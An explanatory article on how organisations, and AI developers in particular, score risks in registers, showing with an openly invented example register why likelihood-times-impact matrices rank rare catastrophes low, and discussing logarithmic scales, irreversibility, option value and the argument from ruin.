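# How AI risk registers score catastrophic risks: irreversibility, velocity, confidence and severity-first escalation

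## What a risk register is and how it scores its entries

A risk register is an organisation's list of what could go wrong for it. Each entry describes one risk, names the person responsible for it, records what the organisation is doing about it and gives it a score. Managers use the scores to decide which risks to deal with first and which to report to the board. Registers are common in many industries, including cybersecurity, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which reviews the evidence on AI with guidance from more than 100 experts. Some organisations keep a register partly to satisfy a regulator.

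Companies that build the most capable AI models, usually called frontier models, face ordinary business risks, such as service outages and court-awarded damages. They also face the risk of disasters on a scale that few companies could ever cause, such as a model giving decisive help to someone making a biological weapon. These disasters may be very unlikely in any one year, so the usual way of scoring risks, which multiplies likelihood by impact, tends to put them near the bottom of the register.

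### The fields of an entry

The International Organization for Standardization defines a risk register as a "record of information about identified risks". This leaves the contents mostly open, and organisations record different things. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, provides a fairly typical template. It has fields for a description of the risk, its likelihood, its impact, an "exposure rating" that combines the two, the planned response and its cost, an owner and a current status.

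The description should be a scenario that runs from cause to consequence. Quinn and colleagues point out that "I'm worried about floods" is no use as an entry because nobody can analyse it. In their improved version, a hurricane causes a storm surge, which floods a data centre and damages critical file servers, so the business loses revenue while it is disrupted. An AI entry such as "misuse" would have the same problem as the flood entry. A usable version would have to specify who misuses which model, for what, and with what result.

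The owner is the person accountable for keeping the risk within the limits the organisation has set. The owner can accept the risk, avoid it by giving up the activity, transfer part of it to someone else (through insurance, for instance) or mitigate it. Mitigation means adding controls, which are measures that make the event less likely or its consequences smaller. For an AI developer, controls might include restrictions on which employees can access an unreleased model, filters that block dangerous answers, and a team on call to deal with incidents.

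A register also needs dates, since an estimate made before a new model came out may no longer hold. The template puts them in a linked "risk detail record", which shows when the risk was first recorded, when it was last assessed and when the next assessment is due, along with the assumptions behind the estimates. This keeps the register short enough to read, but a director who sees only the register gets the estimates without their dates or assumptions.

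*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposes a somewhat fuller entry for AI developers. Besides the owner and the risk level, the entry would track measurable warning signs, such as a model's results on a test of dangerous skills, and measures of how well the controls are working. It would also state how strong the controls must be at each level of warning sign and how much risk should remain once they are in place.

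### Risk before and after controls

The same scenario can have two different scores. Inherent risk is the risk before the organisation's controls are taken into account, and residual risk is what remains after them. Suppose a developer thinks that thieves would probably steal its model if it took no precautions, but that its security makes theft unlikely. The inherent likelihood is high and the residual likelihood is low, and the difference is how much the developer thinks its security reduces the likelihood of theft.

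In practice the distinction is less clear, because almost every organisation has already done something about the risks it has identified. Quinn and colleagues therefore mostly work with "current" risk, the level of risk before any further response. They suggest that organisations might also record a target, the residual risk they would like to reach. A reader of a register therefore has to check which of these a score represents. A low residual score may mean that the risk was small to begin with, or that it was large and the organisation is very confident in its controls.

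### Scales and the coloured matrix

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) divides risk management into five stages: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. Scoring involves several of these stages. In planning, the organisation sets its criteria, including how much risk it will accept. In analysis, it estimates how likely each scenario is and how bad the result would be. In evaluation, it compares these estimates with the criteria and decides which risks are acceptable. So the organisation should define its scales before it scores any particular risk.

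A scale divides the whole range of likelihoods or impacts into bands. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, a guide for people who manage the safety of military equipment, gives three to eight as the typical number of bands; five is common in corporate registers. An organisation can define the bands in words ("remote", "catastrophic"), in rough quantities ("once a year on one site", "a single death") or in strict numerical ranges. Words are quick to apply, but two people may mean different things by "remote". Numerical bands make it possible to say that someone chose the wrong one. Quinn and colleagues recommend using one time frame for every likelihood in a register, because a 10% chance over a year is a very different risk from a 10% chance over a decade.

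With two scales in hand, the organisation can draw a matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. Every entry falls into one cell. Where both scales run from 1 to 5, the commonest arrangement gives each cell a product score, the likelihood rating multiplied by the impact rating:

| Likelihood | Impact 1 | Impact 2 | Impact 3 | Impact 4 | Impact 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
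| 5 | 5 | 10 | **15** | **20** | **25** |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | **12** | **16** | **20** |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | **12** | **15** |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Organisations usually colour the cells green for low scores, amber for medium and red for high, so that a manager can quickly find the highest-scoring risks. Scores of 12 or more are in bold here.

Multiplying the two ratings is a convention, and some matrices don't do it. A British defence standard that the Ministry of Defence reproduces assigns each cell a letter from A to D. A catastrophic accident gets an A if it is frequent, a B if it is remote and a C if it is "incredible", the lowest likelihood band. The International Maritime Organization's matrix adds the two ratings. Its scales are logarithmic, so each step represents a multiple of the one below, and adding the ratings is equivalent to multiplying the underlying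 quantities. Multiplying ratings from 1 to 5 has no such justification unless the register's designers built the scales for multiplication. This matters a good deal for rare events.

An organisation with enough data can skip the bands and estimate losses directly. Quinn and colleagues give the example of a curve showing a roughly 38% chance of losing $5 million or more in a year. They prefer quantitative methods when there is enough data, but accept that there often isn't. A catastrophe that has never happened provides no past losses from which to draw such a curve, which is one reason the simple matrix is still used.

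### The escalation threshold

A board cannot examine every entry in a long register, so organisations set an escalation threshold, the score at which an entry must go to senior management or the board. The Ministry of Defence says the matrix determines which level of management reviews and accepts each risk, so that senior people see the main ones without being "swamped". Large organisations may repeat this at several levels, as units pass their registers upwards and someone at the centre merges them into a shorter list of the most significant risks.

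An entry below the threshold still has an owner and controls, and the owner may be managing it very well. But the board does not have to decide whether the company should run the risk at all or spend more on reducing it, and the owner may not have the authority to decide either question. There can also be a second, lower cut-off, since Quinn and colleagues allow organisations to leave risks with very small exposure out of the register.

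With a threshold of 12, entries in eight of the 25 cells in the matrix above go to the board. Choosing 12 is a judgement about how much the directors can usefully read. A lower threshold would give them more entries and less time for each.

### What outsiders can see of AI developers' registers

AI developers publish a good deal about how they manage risk, but they do not publish their registers, which would show the scores they had actually given their risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve developers with published safety policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. These policies, or safety frameworks, describe how a company plans to test its models and what it will do if they prove dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some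 contain a basic risk matrix.

Risk reports come closer to a risk register. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) explains that rules in California, New York and the European Union call for reports on the risks of models that companies use internally, covering the safeguards and the risk that remains after them. Anthropic published a risk report in February 2026. But companies write these reports for outsiders and keep considerable discretion over what to include, and each report has many topics to cover. Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, and during that time outsiders had very little information about it.

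Public information about how AI companies assess and govern risk is incomplete. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, strongly recommended risk matrices to AI developers but could only assume that some companies already used some of the techniques they reviewed. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found little evidence that independent checks extend beyond particular models and safeguards to company-wide governance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) adds that when a developer has not defined its risk tolerance, it can be unclear how much residual risk it considers acceptable. Outsiders may also be unable to tell who has the final say when a risk is escalated. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) could not establish which body inside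 Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment independently of the company's executives.

The registers that anyone can read are templates. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) offers a draft register for organisations that use AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. It supports each risk with a real example or an academic study. One entry concerns an agent that overwhelms a database with poor or repeated queries. The draft is useful to a company starting a register, but it doesn't show what an AI developer tells its own board. Public evidence about developers' registers is therefore mostly indirect, and any claim that a particular company scores its catastrophic risks too low (or scores them well) is an inference from other documents.

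### An invented register

Since no real one is available, an invented register has to serve for working through the arithmetic. It belongs to an imaginary AI developer, and its figures are not estimates of any real company's risks. The imaginary developer uses these bands:

| Rating | Likelihood in a year | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 1% | Under $1 million |
| 2 | 1 to 5% | Up to $10 million |
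| 3 | 5 to 20% | Up to $100 million |
| 4 | 20 to 60% | Up to $1 billion |
| 5 | Above 60% | Above $1 billion, or more than 50 deaths |

The top impact band starts near the threshold for catastrophic risk in California's frontier AI law. All scores measure residual risk, and entries that score 12 or more go to the board.

| Entry (invented) | Likelihood | Impact | Score | Goes to the board? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
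| Service outage | 5 | 3 | 15 | Yes |
| Leak of user data | 4 | 3 | 12 | Yes |
| Copyright judgment | 3 | 4 | 12 | Yes |
| Theft of model weights | 2 | 5 | 10 | No |
| Defamation by a chatbot | 4 | 2 | 8 | No |
| Decisive help to a mass-casualty biological attack | 1 | 5 | 5 | No |

The board sees the outage, the data leak and the copyright judgment, which are all serious for a business. It does not see the register's two catastrophic entries, those whose plausible worst outcome falls in the top impact band. One is the theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, which would let a thief run it without the developer's safeguards. The other is the biological attack, which ranks last of the six entries, below libel by a chatbot.

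The theft entry also shows how much a score can depend on the controls. If the developer put the inherent likelihood at 4, the inherent score would be 4 × 5 = 20, well over the threshold. Credit for its security lowers the likelihood to 2 and the score to 10, so the board would never see the entry or be asked whether the security deserved that much credit.

Other people filling in a register for a frontier developer might rank the risks very differently. Gomez and colleagues include a short register in their paper, also purely illustrative, in which theft of the weights by a state and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons share the highest rating of the five entries, 15. The paper gives only the final ratings, but if they are products of two 1-to-5 scales, 15 can only be 3 × 5 or 5 × 3, so the likelihood rating must be at least 3. On the imaginary developer's bands,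 that would mean a chance of at least 5% a year. The developer's own biological entry scores only 5 because its chance is put at under 1% a year.

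## Why multiplying likelihood by impact ranks rare catastrophes low

In the invented register, the board sees only entries that score at least 12. A catastrophic entry has the top impact rating of 5, so it needs a likelihood rating of at least 3, which means an estimated chance of 5% or more for the coming year. A 4% annual chance of mass deaths gets a likelihood rating of 2 and scores 10, so the board doesn't see it, although a risk that runs at 4% a year has about a one-in-three chance of happening within a decade.

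Entries below the line can have large expected losses (probability multiplied by the size of the loss). If the biological attack has a 0.5% chance a year and would do $1 trillion of harm, counting deaths and economic damage, its expected loss is $5 billion a year. If the service outage has an 80% chance and would cost $30 million, its expected loss is $24 million. The attack's expected loss is about 200 times larger, yet the outage scores three times as high, 15 against 5. The $1 trillion is only an assumption, and most of the harm would fall on people other than the developer. But even at a hundredth of that figure, the attack's expected loss would be about twice the outage's.

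The register ranks rare catastrophes low for three reasons. Its ratings are ranks, and multiplying ranks does not give an expected loss. Its top impact band has no upper limit. It also puts each entry in a single cell, although the event could have many different outcomes.

### Multiplying ranks

A rating from 1 to 5 is ordinal, meaning it gives only an order. Finishing fourth in a race does not mean taking twice as long as the runner who finished second. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, points out that nobody would multiply the words "high" and "moderate", but that multiplying them looks reasonable once 3 and 2 replace the words.

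The ratings in the invented register are far from proportional to the probabilities and losses they represent. The outage's likelihood rating is five times the attack's (5 versus 1), but its probability is 160 times as high (80% versus 0.5%). Moving from 3 to 4 on the impact scale raises the rating by a third but multiplies the upper limit of the loss by ten.

Krisper gives an example in which multiplying the scores reverses the order of two risks. A car leaks half a litre of oil every week, and a plane leaks 100 litres every six months. The car scores 2 for impact and 3 for frequency, which gives 6. The plane scores 4 for impact and 1 for frequency, which gives 4. The car therefore ranks higher, although it leaks only 26 litres a year and the plane leaks 200. The paper puts the car's yearly total at about 100 litres, which doesn't follow from half a litre a week.

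The ranking can even depend on which end of the scale is numbered 1. *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, 2014) gives an oil-drilling example with three possible outcomes: a severe loss of drilling fluid, a problem controlling the well and a blowout. If 6 is the worst rating, the blowout ranks last. If 1 is the worst rating, so that the lowest product marks the biggest risk, the blowout ranks first. With the midpoint costs used elsewhere in the paper, the blowout has an expected loss of $2.5 million, roughly double that of either of the others.

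The same thing happens to the invented register:

| Entry (invented) | Score if 5 is worst | Rank | Score if 1 is worst | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service outage | 5 × 3 = 15 | 1 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 |
| Leak of user data | 4 × 3 = 12 | 2= | 2 × 3 = 6 | 4= |
| Copyright judgment | 3 × 4 = 12 | 2= | 3 × 2 = 6 | 4= |
| Theft of model weights | 2 × 5 = 10 | 4 | 4 × 1 = 4 | 2 |
| Defamation by a chatbot | 4 × 2 = 8 | 5 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 6 |
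| Help to a biological attack | 1 × 5 = 5 | 6 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 3 |

The attack climbs from last place to third and the theft from fourth to second, although nobody has changed an estimate.

Arithmetic on ratings can be meaningful if the scales are logarithmic, like those of the International Maritime Organization's matrix. Suppose each step on both scales represents a tenfold increase. A likelihood rating of L then stands for a probability of roughly a × 10^L, and an impact rating of I for a loss of roughly b × 10^I, where a and b are constants. The expected loss is the product of these two quantities, roughly ab × 10^(L + I), so it depends on the sum of the ratings. Entries rated 1 and 5, 2 and 4, or 3 and 3 all have a sum of 6 and about the same expected loss, but multiplying their ratings gives 5, 8 and 9. Among entries with about the same expected loss, multiplication gives the lowest scores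 to those whose ratings are furthest apart, such as rare catastrophes.

Krisper describes a car-safety standard, ISO 26262, that adds its ratings for this reason. Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, adds the ratings in his own example but thinks multiplying them would work just as well for setting priorities. That isn't always true, because an entry rated 1 and 5 ranks above one rated 2 and 3 if the ratings are added (6 against 5) but below it if they are multiplied (5 against 6).

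At least one AI developer scores hazards from 1 to 64 by multiplying ratings for likelihood, severity and several other factors, according to a published framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The reviewers who assessed the framework could not tell how the company arrived at each rating.

### A top band without a ceiling

A $2 billion loss and a million deaths both get an impact rating of 5 in the invented register. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, calls this "range compression", where very different risks get identical ratings. Any scale with bands does this to some extent. The UK Ministry of Defence notes that where each band is ten times the one below, risks in the same cell can differ by a factor of 100. If the top band is open-ended, the difference has no limit.

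Thomas and colleagues found the same feature in the drilling matrix, where the top band starts at $20 million. A $20 million loss therefore falls in the same band as a $50 billion loss, which is about what the Macondo blowout cost BP. In aviation, a guest writer for Wolters Kluwer complains that an example severity table from the International Civil Aviation Organization puts one or two deaths in the same category as mass casualties.

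Stopping the scale where the imaginary developer does makes sense only if the register is meant to record the developer's own losses. A loss of a few billion dollars might bankrupt the company, so the difference between losing $2 billion and $1 trillion may not matter much to its shareholders. But the top band also includes any event with more than 50 deaths, and it matters to the people at risk in a biological attack whether 60 people die or a million.

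### One cell for many outcomes

To put an entry in a cell, its owner has to choose one likelihood and one impact. The Ministry of Defence gives the example of a fire, which might do no harm or might kill several people, and admits it can be hard to know which combination to use.

The choice can change the score a great deal. For example, the developer might add an entry for criminals using its model in a cyberattack, with an estimated 40% chance of such an attack in a year. In 98 cases out of 100 the damage would be about $5 million, but in the other two the attack would spread and cost $20 billion. If the owner scores the typical attack, the entry gets 4 × 2 = 8. If the owner scores the worst case, its probability is 40% × 2% = 0.8%, so the entry gets 1 × 5 = 5. Neither score is high enough to go to the board, even though the expected loss is about $162 million, nearly seven times the outage's.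 Almost all of that loss comes from the two cases in 100. An owner who carelessly pairs the chance of any attack with the damage from the worst one gets 4 × 5 = 20, which overstates the risk.

Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, uses earthquake damage to illustrate a fuller assessment than a matrix gives. Geologists supply the expected number and strength of earthquakes over 20 years, engineers and insurers supply the damage each would do, and a simulation combines them into a spread of possible costs. With a matrix, the same experts have to agree on one category of likelihood and one of impact. Wall adds that even the full spread doesn't capture how strongly the decision-maker wants to avoid the worst outcomes. Expected loss doesn't capture this either. It treats a certain loss of $5 billion as equal to a 0.5% chance of losing $1 trillion, though many people would consider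 the second far worse.

### What Cox proved

Cox asked what a coloured matrix would have to look like to agree with the underlying quantities even roughly. A blog post, Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, explains his argument. Both scales run from 0 to 1 in equal bands, and the true size of a risk is its probability multiplied by its impact. Cox imposes three conditions:

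- **Weak consistency.** Every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- **Betweenness.** A risk that grows steadily in both likelihood and impact cannot jump from green to red without passing through a middle colour.
- **Consistent colouring.** Equal risks get the same colour. No grid can achieve this everywhere, so Cox requires it only for red and green.

Every cell in the lowest likelihood row and the lowest impact column must therefore be green, and no cell in the second row or second column can be red. A three-by-three matrix with three colours has only one permissible colouring.

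A matrix that meets Cox's conditions has to colour the rarest catastrophes green because the lowest likelihood band reaches down to zero. The cell for rare catastrophes therefore contains some risks with almost no expected loss, and the conditions don't allow a red cell to contain a risk smaller than one in a green cell. The theorem does not show that any particular rare catastrophe has a small expected loss. It also requires a maximum impact, which the invented register does not have. In that register, expected losses in the same cell range from nearly zero upwards without limit, so neither red nor green would be a reliable label.

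Cox's conditions also rule out a pass-or-fail line such as an escalation threshold. Risks of equal size lie along a downward-sloping curve, but the edges of the cells are horizontal or vertical. Wherever a red cell touches a green one, some risks on the green side are therefore larger than some on the red side, so weak consistency requires at least one middle colour between them. In the invented register, a 6% chance of losing $110 million scores 12 and goes to the board, with an expected loss of $6.6 million. A 19% chance of losing $95 million scores 9 and is not escalated, though its expected loss is $18 million.

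Cox also found that typical matrices can "correctly and unambiguously" compare less than 10% of randomly selected pairs of hazards. A comparison is unambiguous only if every hazard in one cell is larger than every hazard in the other. In a two-by-two matrix with evenly spread hazards, only the high-high and low-low cells can be compared this way, and the chance that a random pair has one hazard in each is 2 × ¼ × ¼, or one in eight. Real registers are not random samples, so the 10% figure is better evidence of how coarse matrices are than of how often a given company misranks its risks.

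He found that a matrix can be "worse than useless" for hazards whose likelihood falls as their impact rises. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain his example, in which frequency and severity always add up to the same total. Suppose the total is 0.75 and each scale changes from low to high at 0.5. A hazard with severity 0.6 and frequency 0.15 is high on one scale, so the matrix rates it medium, but its true size, severity times frequency, is 0.09. A hazard with severity 0.4 and frequency 0.35 is low on both scales, but its true size is 0.14. With these figures, every medium hazard is smaller than every low one, so using the matrix to pick the larger of the two would always give the wrong answer, while tossing a coin would give the right one half the time.

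In most registers, the more severe risks are probably the less likely ones. Vatanpour and colleagues expect this because organisations have already worked to make the most serious events rare. But Cox's example ranks a rare, severe hazard too high, while the invented register ranks one too low. The difference arises because severity in Cox's example can never exceed 0.75, whereas registers rank catastrophes too low when their true impact is hundreds of times larger than the scale can show. The example is good evidence that matrices are unreliable, but it doesn't explain why they would understate catastrophes in particular.

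Vatanpour and colleagues also tried a matrix on real figures for twelve infections that patients might catch from blood transfusions in Canada. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), as Cox's argument requires. The matrix still separated the low risks from the medium ones correctly, probably in part because its scales were logarithmic. The reversal appeared only when they added four invented infections that fitted the general pattern. They did confirm range compression, as the risks in the green category differed by a factor of 1,000.

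### How common the faults are

Thomas and colleagues looked for these problems in petroleum engineering. From the 527 papers on risk matrices in the Society of Petroleum Engineers' database, they selected 30 that were published since 2000, recommended matrices as best practice and showed one in use. All 30 broke at least one of Cox's rules. In eight, a rare catastrophe in a yellow cell could have a larger expected loss than anything in the red cells. Five of the 30 numbered their scales with 1 as the worst rating, so the reversal in the drilling example could happen in practice.

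Thomas and colleagues also measured how much the ratings distorted the underlying quantities. Their "lie factor" divides the proportional change in the real quantity, from one band to another, by the proportional change in the rating, so a scale with no distortion would have a factor of 1. One paper had an average factor of 96 for consequences and 5,935 for probabilities. Varying the width of the bands in the drilling matrix often changed the order of the three outcomes.

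The sample consists of papers that promote matrices, so it can't show how the whole industry uses them. Thomas and colleagues also didn't examine whether engineers who used these matrices made worse decisions. They say they know of no published study in which matrices improved decisions, even though several industry standards recommend the method.

### The case for keeping the matrix

Talbot accepts most of Cox's criticisms but thinks they overlook the purpose of a risk matrix, which is to help people in a workshop discuss the same risks in the same terms and agree on a rough order of priority. He expects separate teams to reach similar ratings if the organisation describes each risk precisely and defines its bands well. He thinks managers should then use other methods, such as comparing the costs and benefits of each response, to decide what to do. He also objects that critics tend to study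 badly defined matrices in isolation, which is not how a competent risk manager would use them.

Some critics of risk matrices still see a use for them. Thomas and colleagues concede that a matrix may be better than nothing, because any method that gets people talking about risks will help. Cox recommends using matrices cautiously rather than abolishing them, and Vatanpour and colleagues would let a matrix inform decisions but not determine them. Weather services increasingly use matrices to decide on warnings, and Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, try to repair the method rather than replace it.

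Evidence on whether risk matrices communicate well is mixed. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised experiments with 2,699 members of the British public. In the first, people who saw a standard matrix were no better at comparing risks than people who read a short paragraph of text. In the second, people who saw a matrix scored modestly higher on an overall measure of understanding.

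Talbot argues that it hardly matters whether a top-ten risk is third or fourth. That is fair, but it doesn't apply to a risk that never gets near the top. An escalation threshold also uses the matrix in isolation, since the score alone determines what the board sees. The Ministry of Defence, closer to Talbot's approach, recommends using the matrix for an early, coarse sift and then examining high-consequence risks by other methods too.

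A low rank can also be correct. If the chance of the $1 trillion attack were one in ten million a year, its expected loss would be $100,000, and the directors would be right to spend their time on the outage. The two expected losses are equal when the chance of the attack is about one in 42,000 a year, so anyone who thinks it is lower can defend the register's order on expected loss. But the bottom likelihood band covers everything under 1%, so the attack scores 5 whether its chance is 0.5% or one in ten million, and a director who sees the score can't tell which the owner had in mind.

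### What a better impact scale would cure

Extending the impact scale would do little on its own to fix this. The imaginary developer could continue its tenfold steps, with 5 for losses up to $10 billion, 6 up to $100 billion and 7 up to $1 trillion. The attack would then score 1 × 7 = 7, still below defamation by a chatbot.

The developer would also have to rebuild the likelihood scale in tenfold steps and add the ratings instead of multiplying them. A likelihood rating of 5 could mean a chance of 10% or more, 4 could mean 1 to 10%, and 3 could mean 0.1 to 1%, with further bands below. The attack would then score 3 + 7 = 10 and the outage 5 + 3 = 8. This two-step gap represents a factor of about 100, reasonably close to the true factor of 200. Theft of the weights would score 4 + 5 = 9 if it cost between $1 billion and $10 billion, so both catastrophic entries would rank above the outage.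 The developer would need a new escalation threshold, because the old threshold of 12 was chosen for multiplied ratings.

Levine (2012), in *Improving risk matrices*, recommends logarithmic scales because they better separate hazards that differ enormously in size. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) uses likelihood levels ten times apart, including one for chances between one in ten million and one in a million, and its severity levels go up to "Globally Catastrophic". A company that prefers multiplication can get the same effect by changing the labels on its scales. Sutherland and colleagues tested the labels 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 on scales where each band was five times the one below. People who saw these labels answered 10.4 of 18 comparison questions correctly on average, compared with 7.6 for people who saw the labels 1 to 5.

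Better scales therefore fix the faulty arithmetic and the missing ceiling, though some errors near the edges of cells will remain, as in any grid. But the new bands are useful only if somebody can choose between them. The owner of the attack entry used to have to judge only that the chance was under 1% and the harm above $1 billion. Now the owner must say whether the chance is nearer one in 200 or one in 20,000, and there may be very little evidence for either. When all cyberattacks share a single cell, no choice of bands will show that two in 100 account for nearly all the expected damage, so someone has to estimate the range of outcomes and record it. Dollar bands also leave out whether the damage can be repaired. Two $10 billion losses would share a band even if the developer could repair the damage from one within a year and the damage from the other was permanent.

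## Irreversibility: harms that cannot be undone

Irreversibility is the degree to which a harm cannot be undone at any feasible cost or within a relevant time. The word appears in many environmental laws and treaties. The Rio Declaration of 1992 calls for precautions against "serious or irreversible damage". Yet Sunstein's *Irreversibility* (2010) finds that the idea remains poorly defined, though it also plays a large role in medicine and public health.

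Irreversibility differs from severity, which is how much harm an event does. Losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible but hardly matters. A national blackout can be severe even if power returns after a week. Irreversibility also differs from duration, because people may leave a reversible harm unrepaired. A site can stay polluted for 50 years even though cleaning it would take two. Nor is irreversibility the same as a high cost of repair, which assumes that repair is possible. A company might rebuild a destroyed data centre for $10 billion, but no sum of money will make a medical record private again once thousands of strangers have copied it.

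A harm can be irreversible because repair is physically impossible, as with a death, or because it is prohibitively expensive. Sunstein's *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) points out that people can restore even a lost forest at a price, and suggests that reversibility may therefore be a matter of degree.

The people who would have to undo a harm can also lose the ability to do so. An affordable remedy exists, but they no longer have the authority, the skill or an alternative to switch to. Sunstein describes a mild version from American environmental law. Stephen Breyer, then an appeal judge, argued that courts should consider halting projects that officials had approved without properly studying the effects, because officials are less likely to abandon a project once it is nearly complete, even though they could still tear it down.

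### Five hard cases

A death is irreversible for the person who dies, even if the population later returns to its previous size. An assessor therefore has to specify whose situation would need to be restored for the harm to count as reversed. One death and a million deaths are equally irreversible, so the impact rating has to reflect the number of deaths.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them. The developer can delete its own files but not the copies, and it can no longer add safeguards or cut off a user who misuses the model. The online forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* distinguishes effects that fade by default from effects that people could reverse if they tried. Nobody can reverse the spread of published weights, but some of the danger may fade as defences improve.

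The owner of a leaked dataset also cannot recall the copies, but how reversible the harm is depends largely on the data. A user can change a leaked password in a minute, which makes the copy worthless, but nobody can change a diagnosis or a genome. A register entry for "leak of user data" may therefore combine an easily reversed harm with a permanent one, and the entry's owner should split it.

Suppose a cyberattack cuts off a region's electricity and engineers restore it within a week. The damage is mostly reversible, but a few people who relied on electrical medical equipment may have died. If one death made the whole entry irreversible, a large share of serious entries would get the top irreversibility rating, and the board would learn very little from it. A workable rule is to rate the reversibility of the consequence that determined the entry's impact rating. In the invented register,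 the blackout would count as reversible if it reached the top impact band because of economic losses, and as irreversible if it reached that band because more than 50 people died.

**Slow dependence on AI.** Suppose a government hands its benefit payments over to AI agents over a decade. The staff who knew how to calculate a payment retire, and the old software stops working. Officials could have reversed any single step. By the end they can still switch the agents off, but nobody does because millions of people would go unpaid. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, includes gradual loss of control among six catastrophic risks. Chin notes that earlier researchers had listed reversibility as a dimension of harm, but leaves it out of the paper's own seven dimensions. That is a gap for a risk like this one, because the harm doesn't occur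 at any obvious moment.

### The argument from option value

One argument for recording irreversibility separately comes from environmental economics. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published it in 1974, and Claude Henry published a related argument in the same year. In Arrow and Fisher's example, as Sunstein describes it, the authorities must either preserve a redwood forest or let loggers clear it. The argument has four premises:

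1. The decision-maker is uncertain about the future costs and benefits.
2. Some of this uncertainty will go away with time.
3. One choice is irreversible, while the other leaves both choices open.
4. What the decision-maker learns could change the decision.

If all four are true, the reversible choice is worth more than its expected payoff. Economists call this extra value "option value" or "quasi-option value".

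Suppose the imaginary developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Publication would bring the world benefits of $60 million a year for two years. But there is a 10% chance that the model is more dangerous than it looks, in which case criminals would use the published copies to do $800 million of damage in the second year. The expected value of publishing now, in millions of dollars, is:

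60 + 60 − (0.1 × 800) = 40

Never publishing is worth nothing, so a simple comparison favours publishing. The developer could also wait a year and test the model. If the tests always give the right answer, it will publish in the second year in nine cases out of ten and otherwise keep the weights to itself:

0.9 × 60 = 54

Waiting is better by $14 million, even though it gives up a year of benefits. This $14 million is the option value, which the OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines as the expected value of waiting minus that of the better of the two immediate commitments.

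If the developer could recall every copy, it would publish at once, collect the first year's $60 million and recall the model if it proved dangerous. The expected value would be $60 million + $54 million = $114 million, which is $60 million more than the best plan without recall.

The case for waiting depends heavily on how much the developer would learn. If a year of testing revealed nothing, publishing in the second year would have an expected value of $60 million − $80 million = −$20 million, so the developer would never publish and waiting would be worth zero. If the tests caught half of dangerous models, waiting would be worth $17 million, still less than publishing now. Waiting is the better choice only if the tests catch at least about 81% of dangerous models. A company that cites option value as a reason to delay should therefore be able to say what it expects to learn.

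Henry predicted that a rational person who expects to learn more before later choices will take a less irreversible position today. There is some evidence that people reason this way. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, found strong support for the prediction in an experiment. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the prediction holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

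Estimates of how much option value matters vary widely. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as what the forests are worth to the rest of the world. But in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the cost of committing without a chance to learn more was over 75% of the average amount people were willing to pay.

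The OECD also warns against adding option value to a cost-benefit sum as another benefit, because option value is the gain from making decisions in a better order. Likewise, a high irreversibility rating in a register gives directors a reason to ask whether they can wait and what they would learn by waiting, but option value does not justify multiplying the entry's score.

### The argument from ruin

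Option value can matter even for a one-time decision, whereas the argument from ruin is about a risk that an organisation runs repeatedly. The argument assumes that each year brings a small chance of an unrecoverable loss, and that the organisation carries on with the activity until the loss happens. If the chance is p each year, the chance of ruin within n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A 1% annual chance over 50 years gives 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39.5%.

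Recoverable losses accumulate in the same way, but the organisation can earn back what it lost. After ruin it cannot, which can make averages misleading. Suppose a company grows by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of losing everything for good. After 50 years, it is worth on average 71 times its starting value. A safer company that grows by 8% a year with no chance of ruin is worth 47 times its starting value. The risky company has the higher average, but that average combines a 60.5% chance of being worth 117 times its starting value with a 39.5% chance of being worth nothing.

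An investor with small stakes in hundreds of such companies can sensibly go by the average outcome if the companies fail independently of one another. The average is a poor guide for someone with all their savings in one company, or for a population exposed to a biological attack.

A register that covers only the year ahead won't show this accumulation. In the invented register, a catastrophe with a 1% annual chance could score 10 every year for 50 years without the board ever seeing it.

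The 39.5% figure assumes that the annual chance never changes. If it halved every ten years, the cumulative chance over 50 years would be about 18%. The argument also applies only to ruin, which requires a loss that is both irreversible and large enough to end everything that depends on avoiding it. A leaked diagnosis, for example, is permanent but rarely ruins anyone.

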